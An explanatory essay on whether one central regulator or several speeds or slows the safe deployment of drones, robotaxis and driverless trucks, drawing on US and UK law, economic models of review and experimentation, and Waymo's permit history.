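# Does centralized regulation speed or slow the safe deployment of autonomous systems?

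## What centralized regulation means, and how to measure safe and fast deployment

Regulation is centralized to the degree that one body holds the powers to set rules for a technology and to approve, inspect and stop it across a whole country or bloc of countries. Governments have to choose how far to centralize their oversight of autonomous systems, which are machines and software that act without a person directing each step. Examples include drones, software that reads medical scans, and cars with an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does all the driving, at least within set conditions, without a person supervising. Governments now face the same choice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some people expect a single national regulator to bring good systems into use sooner, while others expect it to be slow or to make mistakes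 that nobody else can correct.

The United States has both centralized and divided regulation. A single aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), oversees drones. For robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the design of the car, states decide whether it may carry the public, and in some places cities regulate it too. California divides the state's role between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge for rides, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). But drone regulation is not entirely centralized either. According to the FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet*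 (2023), states and cities may still choose where drones take off and land, and at least 44 states passed drone laws of some kind in the decade after 2013.

### The constitution and the location of a power

In a federal state, the constitution reserves some powers to states or provinces, while in a unitary state the central government grants the regions whatever powers they have. Neither system determines which level of government regulates a particular activity. The United States is federal, but no state may regulate the safety of drone flight, and in the FAA's view a state may not even copy the federal rules and enforce them as its own.

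Britain is a unitary state, but under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* the national authority cannot permit a taxi-like automated service without the consent of every local licensing authority where it may run. Under the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a service is taxi-like if it would need a taxi or private hire licence with a human driver. The Act treats an authority as having consented if it does not respond within six weeks or refuses without giving written reasons. The scheme took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026).

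A British licensing authority can refuse a robotaxi service, but San Diego cannot. When San Diego's transit agency protested in 2026 that cities and counties should have a say, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission replied that the commission had already settled the matter and that local control was not a valid ground for protest.

The constitution affects how easily an arrangement can change. Parliament could repeal the local veto with an ordinary Act, while the central government in a federal state may need a constitutional amendment to take back a reserved power. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because Congress could displace much of what American states do about cars but has not done so. *Federalism as Compared to What?*, a comparative study in law and political science, argues that many supposed virtues of federalism are effects of decentralization, which unitary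 states can also have. It also associates unitary systems with better economic and social outcomes, but that finding concerns whole countries and seems a weak guide to who should license a robotaxi.

### Five powers

Regulation also consists of several powers. The law professors Camacho and Glicksman (2014), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, argued that legislatures should decide the right degree of centralization separately for each function of government. American air-pollution law already works this way: the federal Environmental Protection Agency sets national air-quality standards, and the states draw up plans to meet them. A short version of the argument, the Center for Progressive Reform's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority*, lists ten functions, including funding, research and planning. Five powers matter most for autonomous systems. One of them, deciding liability,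 is not among those ten functions. Courts hold that power, and the prospect of a lawsuit affects what a maker is willing to release.

| Power | What it covers | American drone | Californian robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | The technical rules that every product must meet | FAA | NHTSA |
| Approving | Whether the product may go on sale or into use at all | FAA | The maker certifies its own car; NHTSA grants exemptions |
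| Permitting local operation | Where, when and for whom it may run | FAA in the air; states and cities for take-off sites | DMV for roads, utilities commission for paid rides |
| Monitoring and recalling | Watching the product in use, and restricting or withdrawing it | FAA | NHTSA for recalls, DMV for the state permit |
| Deciding liability | Who pays after harm | Mostly state courts | Mostly state courts |

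A country can centralize any row of this table without centralizing the others. The European Union, for instance, writes one set of rules for medical devices but leaves certification to many notified bodies, which are private or public organisations that member states designate.

A central regulator can have the power to set a rule without having used it. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the US government proposed in June 2026 to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. But Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that federal officials were still developing rules on how such cars should behave on the road, so there was not yet a federal rule on road behaviour.

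Camacho and Glicksman also warn that reformers often confuse centralization, overlap and coordination, which are three separate matters. Their example is President Obama's 2012 proposal to merge six trade and business agencies into one department, which responded to complaints about duplicated work and poor coordination. The merger alone would have fixed neither problem, because the new department's four divisions would still have had overlapping duties. Lawmakers could have ended the duplication without a merger by giving each existing agency a distinct job.

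California's two robotaxi agencies, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission, are a useful test of the distinction. Their duties barely overlap, and they coordinate, since the commission will not consider a company that lacks a DMV permit. A company therefore has to pass the DMV's review before it can finish the commission's. Merging the agencies would shorten the wait only if the merged agency did both reviews at once.

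### Preemption and the forms of approval

Preemption means that national law displaces state or local law. Under floor preemption, national law sets a minimum and states may be stricter. The U.S. federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require more. Under ceiling preemption, states may be neither looser nor stricter than the national standard. If a ceiling governed the brakes of automated cars, a state with icy roads could not require a shorter stopping distance. The FAA's authority over flight safety goes further, because it bars states from regulating the field at all, even with identical rules.

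Buzbee (2009), a law professor, found that ceilings had been far less common than floors in American law. An earlier Buzbee article, *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), disputed the idea that the two are mirror images. A floor leaves other regulators and the courts able to act if the national standard turns out to be weak or out of date. A ceiling leaves the entire decision to one institution at one moment, and Buzbee doubted that one institution would reliably choose well, because agencies are prone to inertia, poor information and capture, in which regulation comes to serve all or part of the regulated industry instead of the public. Free-market advocates answer that finality is the whole purpose of a ceiling, since it lets a manufacturer plan around one rule. Both arguments may be right, and the choice between them depends on how good the first national standard is likely to be and how often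 anyone will revise it. Revision probably matters more for a technology that changes every few months than it did for the chemical plants Buzbee had in mind.

Regulators also differ in when they act. Under prior approval, a regulator must agree before a product is sold or used. California, for example, requires a company to get a permit before it carries passengers. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the regulator acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. American carmakers put new models on sale this way. Type approval is prior approval of a design, and it covers every unit built to that design. In Europe, a carmaker submits a model to a national authority, and once the model is approved, every car of that model may go on sale.

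Real systems mix these forms. A carmaker that wants to depart from an American standard must first get an exemption, which is a form of prior approval within a self-certifying system. In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin without an exemption, and Techdirt, a site openly hostile to the company, reported in September, after the launch, that NHTSA was investigating.

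### Two kinds of error

Any of these arrangements can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets an unsafe system into use, as when a regulator clears a car that cannot recognise a closed lane. A false rejection keeps out or delays a safe system, as when a regulator holds back a car that would have crashed less often than the people now driving. Delay counts as a false rejection because a year's wait for a safe system allows whatever harm the system would have prevented during that time.

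Both definitions depend on what "safe" means, and safety has to be judged against an alternative. A robotaxi that injures people is still an improvement if human drivers would have injured more people on the same trips. A drone delivery that replaces a van trip has a different benchmark from one that replaces no trip.

### Measuring speed and safety

Five measures cover most of what a regulator's record can show.

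The simplest measure of speed is the time from application to decision. On 28 January 2026 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an expansion of its service. The commission decided on 14 August, 198 days later. But the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved the same expansion on 21 November 2025, and counting from that date the wait was 266 days. Waymo took 68 of those days to file its application with the commission. A single published figure for "approval time" doesn't show which start date was used or who caused the delays, and it leaves out companies that looked at the requirements and never applied.

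The time from first request to routine public use is a broader measure because it includes the years before an application process exists. Congress first told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the general rule for flight beyond the remote pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS) was still not final on 3 December 2026, more than fourteen years later and four days before a statutory deadline. The start date is open to argument, though, because the 2012 instruction concerned drones in general, and small drones have flown commercially within sight of their pilots for much of that time. "Routine" use has to exclude trials and one-off permissions, or nearly every country will seem to have reached it early.

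Miles, flights or patients treated are a much better sign of deployment than the number of permits. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 36 companies with permits to test automated cars in the state with a human driver aboard. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles there from 2023 on.

Harm per unit of use, set against the human or existing alternative, is the central safety measure. For cars it is a ratio of two rates:

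(injuries per mile in automated cars) ÷ (injuries per mile with human drivers on comparable roads)

A ratio below 1 favours the autonomous system. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, a ratio of 0.18, and 95% fewer serious ones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* repeats these figures from the company. Most disputes are about which roads count as comparable, because city streets and freeways produce different crashes.

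Deaths are harder to use than injuries because they are rare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 61.5 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate is about 3/n. For 61.5 million miles, that limit is roughly 4.9 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate. A fleet with no deaths over that distance could still be deadlier than the average driver, so comparisons this early have to rely on injuries and crashes.

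The last measure is the time from first warning to corrective action. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of a Californian freeway, and six days later the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. But Potter also reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over the same fault with construction zones and had filed a federal recall report in June, and that the DMV described the November incident as part of a recurring pattern. Counted from May, the interval is about six months. Counting from November measures how fast the agency reacted to one incident, while counting from May measures whether the first fix worked, which is closer to what a passenger would care about. The reach of an action also matters. The DMV's authority ends at the state line, yet Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, three of which (Phoenix,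 Miami and Austin) are outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

A regulator can record no injuries by approving nothing, or decide very quickly by approving everything. Evaluations therefore have to report speed and harm together, for the same system over the same period.

### What else differs between countries

Comparisons between countries can mislead even when the data are good, because countries differ in more than the number of regulators. The most obvious difference is the form of approval. A country that lets manufacturers certify their own compliance will nearly always look faster than one that requires prior approval, however many agencies it has, because little of its regulatory process happens before launch.

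The legal default where no rule exists may matter just as much. In the United States, automated cars are on the road without federal rules on how they behave, but drone pilots need individual permission to fly beyond their visual line of sight (BVLOS) because there is no general rule allowing it. California also prohibited driverless heavy trucks, as FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* explains, until the DMV changed its rules in April 2026. Identically designed agencies would produce very different delays under these defaults.

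That trucking dispute also shows how much labour politics matters. Unions backed several bills to restrict or ban driverless trucks in California, and the governor vetoed at least one. After the DMV adopted regulations allowing testing, the Teamsters union (2026) announced a suit to have them repealed, arguing that the state had not properly studied the danger of 80,000-pound vehicles without drivers. This kind of delay reflects how well drivers are organised, and a single national regulator would face the same pressure.

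Companies tend to deploy first near their engineers and to apply first where the market justifies the cost of applying. California has seen more automated driving than almost anywhere else, partly because the developers are there. A small country with no developers may have a quick and competent regulator that has not yet received an application, and its deployment record will look the same as that of a country that refused permission.

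Agency budgets are the easiest of these differences to overlook. Two regulators with the same legal powers will decide at different speeds if one has three times as many engineers to read applications. A country that merges its agencies often changes their funding in the same law, so faster decisions after the merger may result as much from the new money as from the new structure.

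## Why the number of regulators changes delay and error

If a country merged its regulators but kept their total budget, staff and legal powers the same, companies would probably still notice a difference, because the number of bodies that have to agree affects how long a review takes and which mistakes get through. Most of the theory on this comes from economics, and the central results are simple enough to check by hand.

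### The premises on each side

The usual case for one regulator starts with compliance costs. A company that faces one set of rules pays once to learn them and test against them. Fifty sets cost more if they really differ and if the cost of meeting each is mostly fixed, so that a company with ten cars pays about as much as one with a thousand. States could get most of the same saving without merging their regulators by copying one another's rules and accepting one another's test results. There is little direct evidence. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, found that contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships had higher compliance costs where agencies overlapped more, but public works contracts are very different from robotaxi permits.

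The next premise is that few engineers can judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One agency might hire twenty such engineers, while fifty agencies competing for the same people would mostly fail to hire them. This assumes that the central agency pays enough to recruit them and that local agencies cannot share a laboratory.

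Regulation can also have spillovers, which are effects on people outside the regulator's territory. A state that blocks driverless trucks raises costs for shippers in other states, who have no vote there. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* gives the standard economic test, which is that local provision suits public services whose benefits stay within one jurisdiction. A robotaxi service that never leaves Phoenix nearly meets this test, while long-haul trucking clearly does not.

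Finally, a single regulator removes the holdout problem. If a truck route crosses ten counties, each with a veto, and each independently consents with probability 0.9, all ten consent only about 35% of the time. A city's veto over a taxi service is less serious, since a city that refuses usually loses only its own service.

The case for several regulators also depends on assumptions that can fail. Local experiments produce information only if localities try different things and record the results in a comparable way. Mistakes stay local only if the harm does, and a fault in software that runs in every state will probably appear in all of them. A second regulator catches what the first missed only if it looks at something the first did not. But with a single regulator, nobody else can act when it gets something wrong.

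A single regulator's quality may also be less steady. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, modelled organizations whose managers choose their successors and found that managerial quality varies more over time when that power is centralized. A very capable decision maker does a lot of good in such a system, and a poor one presumably does a lot of damage.

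### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz also built the standard model of how separate approvals combine, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They were comparing bureaucracies with markets, but their model fits regulators well. Two fallible reviewers judge a mix of good and bad projects. In a hierarchy, a project must pass the first reviewer and then the second. In a polyarchy, a project needs only one acceptance, so if one reviewer rejects it, it can go to the other.

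Suppose two reviewers judge a project independently, and each accepts it with probability p. A hierarchy, which requires both to accept, accepts the project with probability p². A polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive for any fallible reviewer (0 < p < 1), so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

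Suppose each regulator independently approves a safe system with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If two regulators must both approve, a safe system gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If approval from either one opens the whole market, a safe system gets through with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

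| Arrangement | Safe system gets in | Unsafe system gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Two, both must agree | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Two, either suffices | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Two, each deciding for half the country | 0.64 everywhere, 0.32 in one half only | 0.04 everywhere, 0.32 in one half only |

Requiring both reviewers to approve a system cuts false approvals by four-fifths but raises false rejections from 20% to 36%. The two arrangements differ only when the reviewers split, in which case a polyarchy approves the system and a hierarchy rejects it. Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 draft of the paper uses this difference to choose between them. The polyarchy is better exactly when the systems that split the reviewers do more good than harm on average. In the example, safe and unsafe systems each split the reviewers 32% of the time, so a split verdict gives no evidence about whether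 a system is safe. The choice then depends on what share of applicants are safe and on how much good or harm an approval does. If nine applications in ten are safe, approving the split cases is worthwhile unless an unsafe approval does more than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good.

A single reviewer's result, p, always lies midway between the two-reviewer results, p² and 2p − p². So whatever the stakes, at least one of the two-reviewer arrangements does at least as well as a single reviewer, ignoring the cost of the second review. This supports having several agencies less than it seems to, because one agency can set up two independent teams.

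The last row of the table describes regulators who each decide only for their own territory, which is roughly how American states permit robotaxis. On average, 80% of the country gets a given safe system and 20% gets a given unsafe one, the same as with one regulator. Only the spread of outcomes changes. An unsafe system reaches everyone with probability 0.04 instead of 0.20, but it reaches at least half the country with probability 0.36. Keeping mistakes local therefore makes nationwide exposure to an unsafe system less likely, but it doesn't reduce average harm unless the half that approved learns from the half that refused, or the other way round.

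More reviewers can reduce both errors at once, rejecting safe systems and approving unsafe ones. If three independent reviewers each judge correctly with probability 0.8 and decide by majority vote, a safe system passes with probability 0.896 and an unsafe one with probability 0.104. According to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), enough reviewers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly however fallible each one was, provided their judgments were better than random. Cost prevents this. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, Sah (1991) objected that a similar theorem for electrical components depends on an infinite number of parts, which to an economist means an infinite price.

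The main weakness of the calculation above is that it ignores how reviewers respond to the arrangement they work in. In the 1985 draft, Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer choose how strict to be. Reviewers in a hierarchy become less strict because each knows that the other will check, and reviewers in a polyarchy become stricter because no one else will. If two regulators who must both agree become lenient enough that each passes 90% of safe systems and 35% of unsafe ones, the joint figures become 0.81 and about 0.12. That is still better than one regulator on both counts, but it admits three times as many unsafe systems as the 0.04 in the table.

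A polyarchy has a related problem, because reviewers see some applications that other reviewers have already rejected. Sah and Stiglitz point out that labelling these applications as rejected lets a reviewer apply a tougher standard to them. A regulator could get the same benefit by requiring applicants to disclose earlier refusals.

### Delay

The effect of the number of regulators on waiting time also depends on whether deployment requires every regulator's approval or only one. Suppose one regulator's review takes 12 months on average and its length is exponentially distributed, so a review still running has the same chance of finishing next month however long it has already taken.

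If three regulators start on the same day and work independently, the first finishes after 12 ÷ 3 = 4 months on average. The second takes another 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months, and the third another 12. A company therefore waits an average of 4 + 6 + 12 = 22 months if it needs all three approvals, or 4 months if it needs only the first decision. MathPages' *Infinite Parallel Redundancy* applies the same reasoning to machine parts, where two parallel parts last one and a half times as long as one on average.

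The first decision may be a refusal, which lengthens the wait. If any approval suffices and each regulator passes a safe system with probability 0.8, a safe system that wins approval waits about 5.5 months on average. If each regulator decides only for its own territory, territories wait 12 months on average, as they would under one national body, but the first gets the system after 4 months and the last after 22. If the three reviews must run one after another, they take 36 months in total, so whether reviews run in sequence or in parallel can matter more than the number of regulators.

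These results depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 12 months, three regulators working in parallel would take as long as one. Real review times under a statutory deadline probably vary less than the exponential distribution assumes, which would bring both the 22-month and 4-month figures closer to 12.

The example also assumes that the second and third regulators bring their own staff, which is where the premise that expertise is scarce matters most. If a government instead split one agency's engineers among the three, and each review then took three times as long, the first decision would take 12 months and the last 66. Companies would wait at least as long as they would with one regulator, and in the worst case years longer.

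### Correlated judgments and redundancy

Both sets of numbers depend on the regulators being independent, and real regulators rarely are. *Redundancy Killers*, a paper on engineering safety, distinguishes two ways failures become linked. One failure can cause another, or an outside event can cause both. Similarly, a second agency may approve a car because the first did, or both may rely on the same crash data from the manufacturer.

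If the correlation between two regulators' verdicts is r, the probability that both approve an unsafe system is 0.04 + 0.16r. At r = 0.5 it is 0.12, and at r = 1 it is 0.20, the same as for a single regulator. Correlation also reduces the advantage of requiring only one approval, because the probability that a safe system gets at least one is 0.96 − 0.16r. At r = 1, the country pays for a second review that adds no information.

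Shared evidence has a similar effect on delay. Suppose six of the 12 months are spent waiting for a road trial that every regulator needs to see, and only the other six vary independently. Three regulators who must all agree then take about 17 months, and the first of the three to decide takes 8.

The best-known argument for overlapping agencies comes from a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau took the rest of the argument from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts if there are enough spares. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's version, that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric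 increases in reliability". If three inspectors each miss a certain fault one time in ten, independently of one another, all three miss it one time in a thousand.

Landau also argued that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces the passage. The blog's 2022 example is rocket launches. The American defence department paid over $400 million on average for a launch, and had little way of knowing that this was too much until a rival company, SpaceX, showed that a launch could cost under $100 million.

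Von Neumann's theorem is about components, and Landau extended it to government by an analogy that is open to several objections. The independence condition is severe. Brooker (2023), writing about computer servers, says that adding machines brings an exponential gain only when they fail independently. The fault-catching version also leaves out false rejections. Three regulators who can each stop a system have three chances to catch a dangerous one, but with the pass rates used above they would let through only 51% of safe ones.

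Unlike engines, agencies have motives, and one that expects another to do the checking may do less of its own. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticized earlier work for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed, and modelled agencies that choose how much effort to make and may have different aims from the politicians who oversee them. Governments also rarely design overlap for reliability. More than a dozen American federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), traces such arrangements to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, each keen to protect its own programmes. Overlap that was not designed for reliability may well lack the independence that would make it useful.

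### Local experiments and free-riding

People who argue that states can test policies for one another usually quote Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice. He wrote in his 1932 dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* that a state whose citizens were willing could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. The case concerned an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice and let a state commission refuse one where existing plants met the need. Brandeis acknowledged that the law fostered monopoly and said it was designed to. Because the law protected existing businesses from new competitors, a defender of established taxi firms could cite the dissent as readily as a robotaxi company could.

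Brandeis asserted that there was no risk without trying to prove it, and he did not say whether other states would gain anything from the result. In the same passage, he wrote that the states and the nation must both have the power to experiment. He was urging judges to leave legislatures alone, and he said little about which level of government should run the trials.

States do copy one another's laws. Ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Strumpf (2002) repeats the story in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* because copying creates a problem for the laboratory argument. Suppose a trial of driverless trucks places a burden of 3 units, in risk and staff time, on the state that runs it, and the information is worth 2 units to that state and 2 to its neighbour. Neither state will run the trial,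 because the burden exceeds its own benefit and it would rather free-ride on the other's trial. One authority responsible for both states would run it, because the combined benefit of 4 exceeds the burden of 3.

In Strumpf's basic model, two regions choose in each of two periods between a policy with a known result and a new one with an uncertain result. The more similar the regions are, the more a trial in one reveals about the other. A central government counts the benefit to both regions but has to apply the same policy everywhere. Strumpf proves that, unless one option is clearly better from the start, the central government experiments more than the regions would on their own once the correlation between the regions' results passes a threshold, and that this threshold falls as the number of regions rises. When regions are more similar, a uniform trial is more useful, and a region deciding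 for itself has more reason to wait for another region's trial.

There is an exception when several new policies are available. Two regions may then try different ones, because each learns more by testing a policy its neighbour is not. Strumpf also measures the quantity of experimentation rather than welfare, and shows that the central government may run too many experiments as well as too few.

Strumpf's assumption that a central government must apply one policy everywhere matters a lot here. A national regulator that can license a trial in one city gets the information without exposing the whole country, which is better than anything Strumpf's central government can do. Strumpf defends the assumption by pointing to constitutions that protect local powers and to voters who would resent getting the least promising trial. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman,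 2007) questions both the assumption and the laboratory argument itself.

Strumpf's districts decide only whether to experiment. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2015) also let them choose what kind of policy to try. Districts would do best collectively if they tested policies close to what their neighbours could use. But when fairly similar districts act independently, each tries something its neighbour will find unattractive, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial. For instance, a state might write its robotaxi rules around its own desert highways.

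Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that stays out at first and later imposes one district's policy on all of them. Callander calls this a "clumsy central government" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015). Under this arrangement, each district has a reason to develop a successful policy with wider appeal, because it may otherwise have to adopt a neighbour's. But imposing one policy is wasteful when the districts differ. In the two-district model in their 2013 working paper, leaving the districts free to choose their own policies is better whenever a trial has at least an even chance of success. Below that, later harmonization can be better, mainly when the districts are similar and trials are expensive.

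With n districts and a success probability of p, freedom is always better once n reaches 1/p. For 50 states, harmonization could therefore win only if a trial succeeded less than 2% of the time. In Strumpf's model, by contrast, more regions favour the centre. The results differ because Strumpf's central government orders the trials itself and gets credit for the number it runs, while Callander and Harstad's can only choose among trials that the districts have already run. With 50 districts, a state's own success is very likely to be passed over for another state's. In Callander and Harstad's two-district model, later harmonization is better if matching rules are valuable enough in themselves, as they would be for trucks that cross state lines.

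None of this is evidence about how real governments behave. Strumpf noted that earlier studies had documented copying between states but had not tested whether it slowed innovation. Taylor observed in *Political decentralization and technological innovation* that social scientists had accepted but never rigorously tested the broader belief that decentralized countries are better for new technology.

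### What would count as evidence

The models disagree because they make different assumptions, and researchers can check most of those assumptions against the record for a particular technology.

| What to check | Favours one regulator | Favours several |
|---|---|---|
| Where the waiting time goes | Companies wait on a second or third body after the first has approved | Companies wait in one agency's queue, with nowhere else to apply |
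| What later reviews find | Later reviewers repeat the first review on the same data | Later reviewers find faults in evidence that the first never saw |
| How rules differ | Makers redesign products or repeat tests to satisfy different rules | States copy rules or accept one another's tests |
| How states learn | Many states wait, and few run trials | States try different rules, publish comparable results and revise |
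| How far a bad approval reaches | One faulty system causes harm in every state anyway | Some states refuse it or stop it before others do |
| Who has the experts | Local agencies lack engineers and rely on the maker | Local agencies have their own engineers and use them |

The row on later reviews is the hardest to interpret. A second regulator that almost never objects might be duplicating good work, or it might be passing along the first regulator's mistakes. Approval records look the same in both cases, so the difference appears only later, in crashes, recalls and injuries involving systems that both regulators approved.

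## Automated vehicles in the United States: several regulators for one car

Driverless taxis have carried members of the public in the United States since 2020 under rules that differ from state to state, so their record can be used to test some of the assumptions in the economic models. It includes quick and slow approvals, and a case in which one company misled several agencies at once.

### Who decides what

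Under American law, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. That division was clear when every driver was a person. An automated driving system is both equipment and driver, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it.

NHTSA explains in its notice on an application from Zoox that a manufacturer may not sell a vehicle that fails any Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. Manufacturers certify compliance themselves, and no standard covers how an automated system drives. A company that adds sensors and computers to an ordinary car but keeps the steering wheel and mirrors therefore needs no federal permission to carry passengers. Waymo built its service this way, using converted Jaguars.

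NHTSA acts mainly after launch, and until 2021 it had no crash-reporting rule for automated cars. Before then, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it learned of their crashes from news stories, local police, or companies that chose to mention them. A standing order now requires companies to report crashes. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, they reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance features. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up questions had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls across the two groups.

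States decide whether a car with nobody at the wheel may use their roads, and they set the rules for registration, insurance and traffic. Since 2018 Arizona has asked companies to certify in writing that their cars obey traffic law and can stop safely if the system fails. Texas asked for less until May 2026, when a 2025 law began to require authorization from the state's motor vehicle department. Cities mostly have no say. San Diego's protest failed in California, and a 2017 Texas law bars cities from regulating automated cars.

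Under the federal vehicle safety statute, once NHTSA sets a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep only an identical standard for that aspect. States have been able to regulate automated driving partly because NHTSA has never set a standard for it. The agency began work on one in March 2026, so states could lose some of this authority without any new law from Congress.

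### Waymo in Arizona and California

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has gone through both a permissive state and a demanding one.

| Date | State | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Arizona | Transport department licenses Waymo as a ride-hailing company, 12 days after it applied |
| October 2018 | California | DMV allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat |
| December 2018 | Arizona | Paid rides begin, mostly with a safety driver |
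| October 2020 | Arizona | Driverless rides open to the general public |
| September 2021 | California | DMV allows commercial use with a safety driver |
| February 2022 | California | Utilities commission allows fares with a safety driver |
| November 2022 | California | Commission allows driverless rides without fares |
| August 2023 | California | Commission allows paid driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours |
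| March 2024 | California | Commission allows expansion to Los Angeles |

Phoenix therefore had public driverless rides 34 months before San Francisco had paid ones. California's rules don't appear to explain the whole gap. Waymo had permission to test without a driver in California from October 2018, but it didn't announce its first driverless trips in San Francisco, with its own employees as passengers, until March 2022. For most of those 41 months the company was apparently not ready. It applied for the last permit in December 2022 and waited about eight months for approval, during which the vote was postponed twice.

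Arizona's record supports the same conclusion. Nearly 33 months passed between Waymo's ride-hailing licence and the opening of driverless rides to everyone, although no regulator was holding the company back. Waymo still had to finish the technology, and the pandemic interrupted its work in 2020.

California's sequence of permits still delayed the company, because each stage depended on an earlier one and the company could not overlap them even when it was ready to. A generous estimate of the delay would be about a year, compared with several years of engineering.

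### Does the patchwork slow deployment?

Waymo's largest fleets were not in the states with the fewest rules when it broke down its fleet of about 2,500 cars in November 2025. They should have been if differing state rules were the main constraint on automated vehicles. Industry groups and the Transportation Department both argue that these differences hold the technology back, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says the "patchwork regulatory landscape" has stifled innovation for years.

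| Place | State's approach | Driverless rides opened | Waymo cars, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Permits from two agencies | 2023 (paid) | About 1,000 |
| Los Angeles | Permits from two agencies | 2024 (paid) | About 700 |
| Phoenix | Company certifies in writing | 2020 | About 500 |
| Austin | No state permit until May 2026 | 2025 | About 200 |
| Atlanta | No special permit | 2025 | About 100 |
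| Washington, D.C. | Driver required | None | None |

Two-thirds of the cars were in California. This is weak evidence that strict rules don't hold back deployment, since California also has dense, rich cities and most of the engineers, and it might have had even more cars under looser rules. But it does show that the country's largest service can operate under two layers of state permits. Washington, which has a ban, has no service.

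Permissive states seem to matter more for companies that have less evidence to show a regulator. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and by early 2026 it had not applied to California for a driverless permit. Being able to choose among states resembles the polyarchy in the economic models, except that each approval covers only one state.

The argument that a patchwork of state rules slows deployment is much stronger for trucks than for robotaxis. A robotaxi company can build a business inside one metropolitan area, but a trucking company whose route crosses a state line needs both states to allow driverless trucks. If one refuses, a human has to take over at the border. Aurora, an automated trucking company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, while California prohibited driverless heavy trucks until April 2026 and now requires testing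 before commercial use. Opposition is also growing. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes public wariness and lawsuits as the industry moves beyond testing.

### The District of Columbia's refusal

Washington, D.C., makes its own traffic and licensing laws, as a state would, and requires a human driver in every automated car. In 2026, Charles Allen, chair of the council's transportation committee, proposed replacing that rule with a permit system. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a July hearing at which Uber, Lyft, Waymo and Tesla broadly supported the plan but objected to its fleet caps and mileage tax. Disabled residents were divided. Some described ride-hailing drivers who refuse passengers with guide dogs, and others feared that the new cars would be no more accessible.

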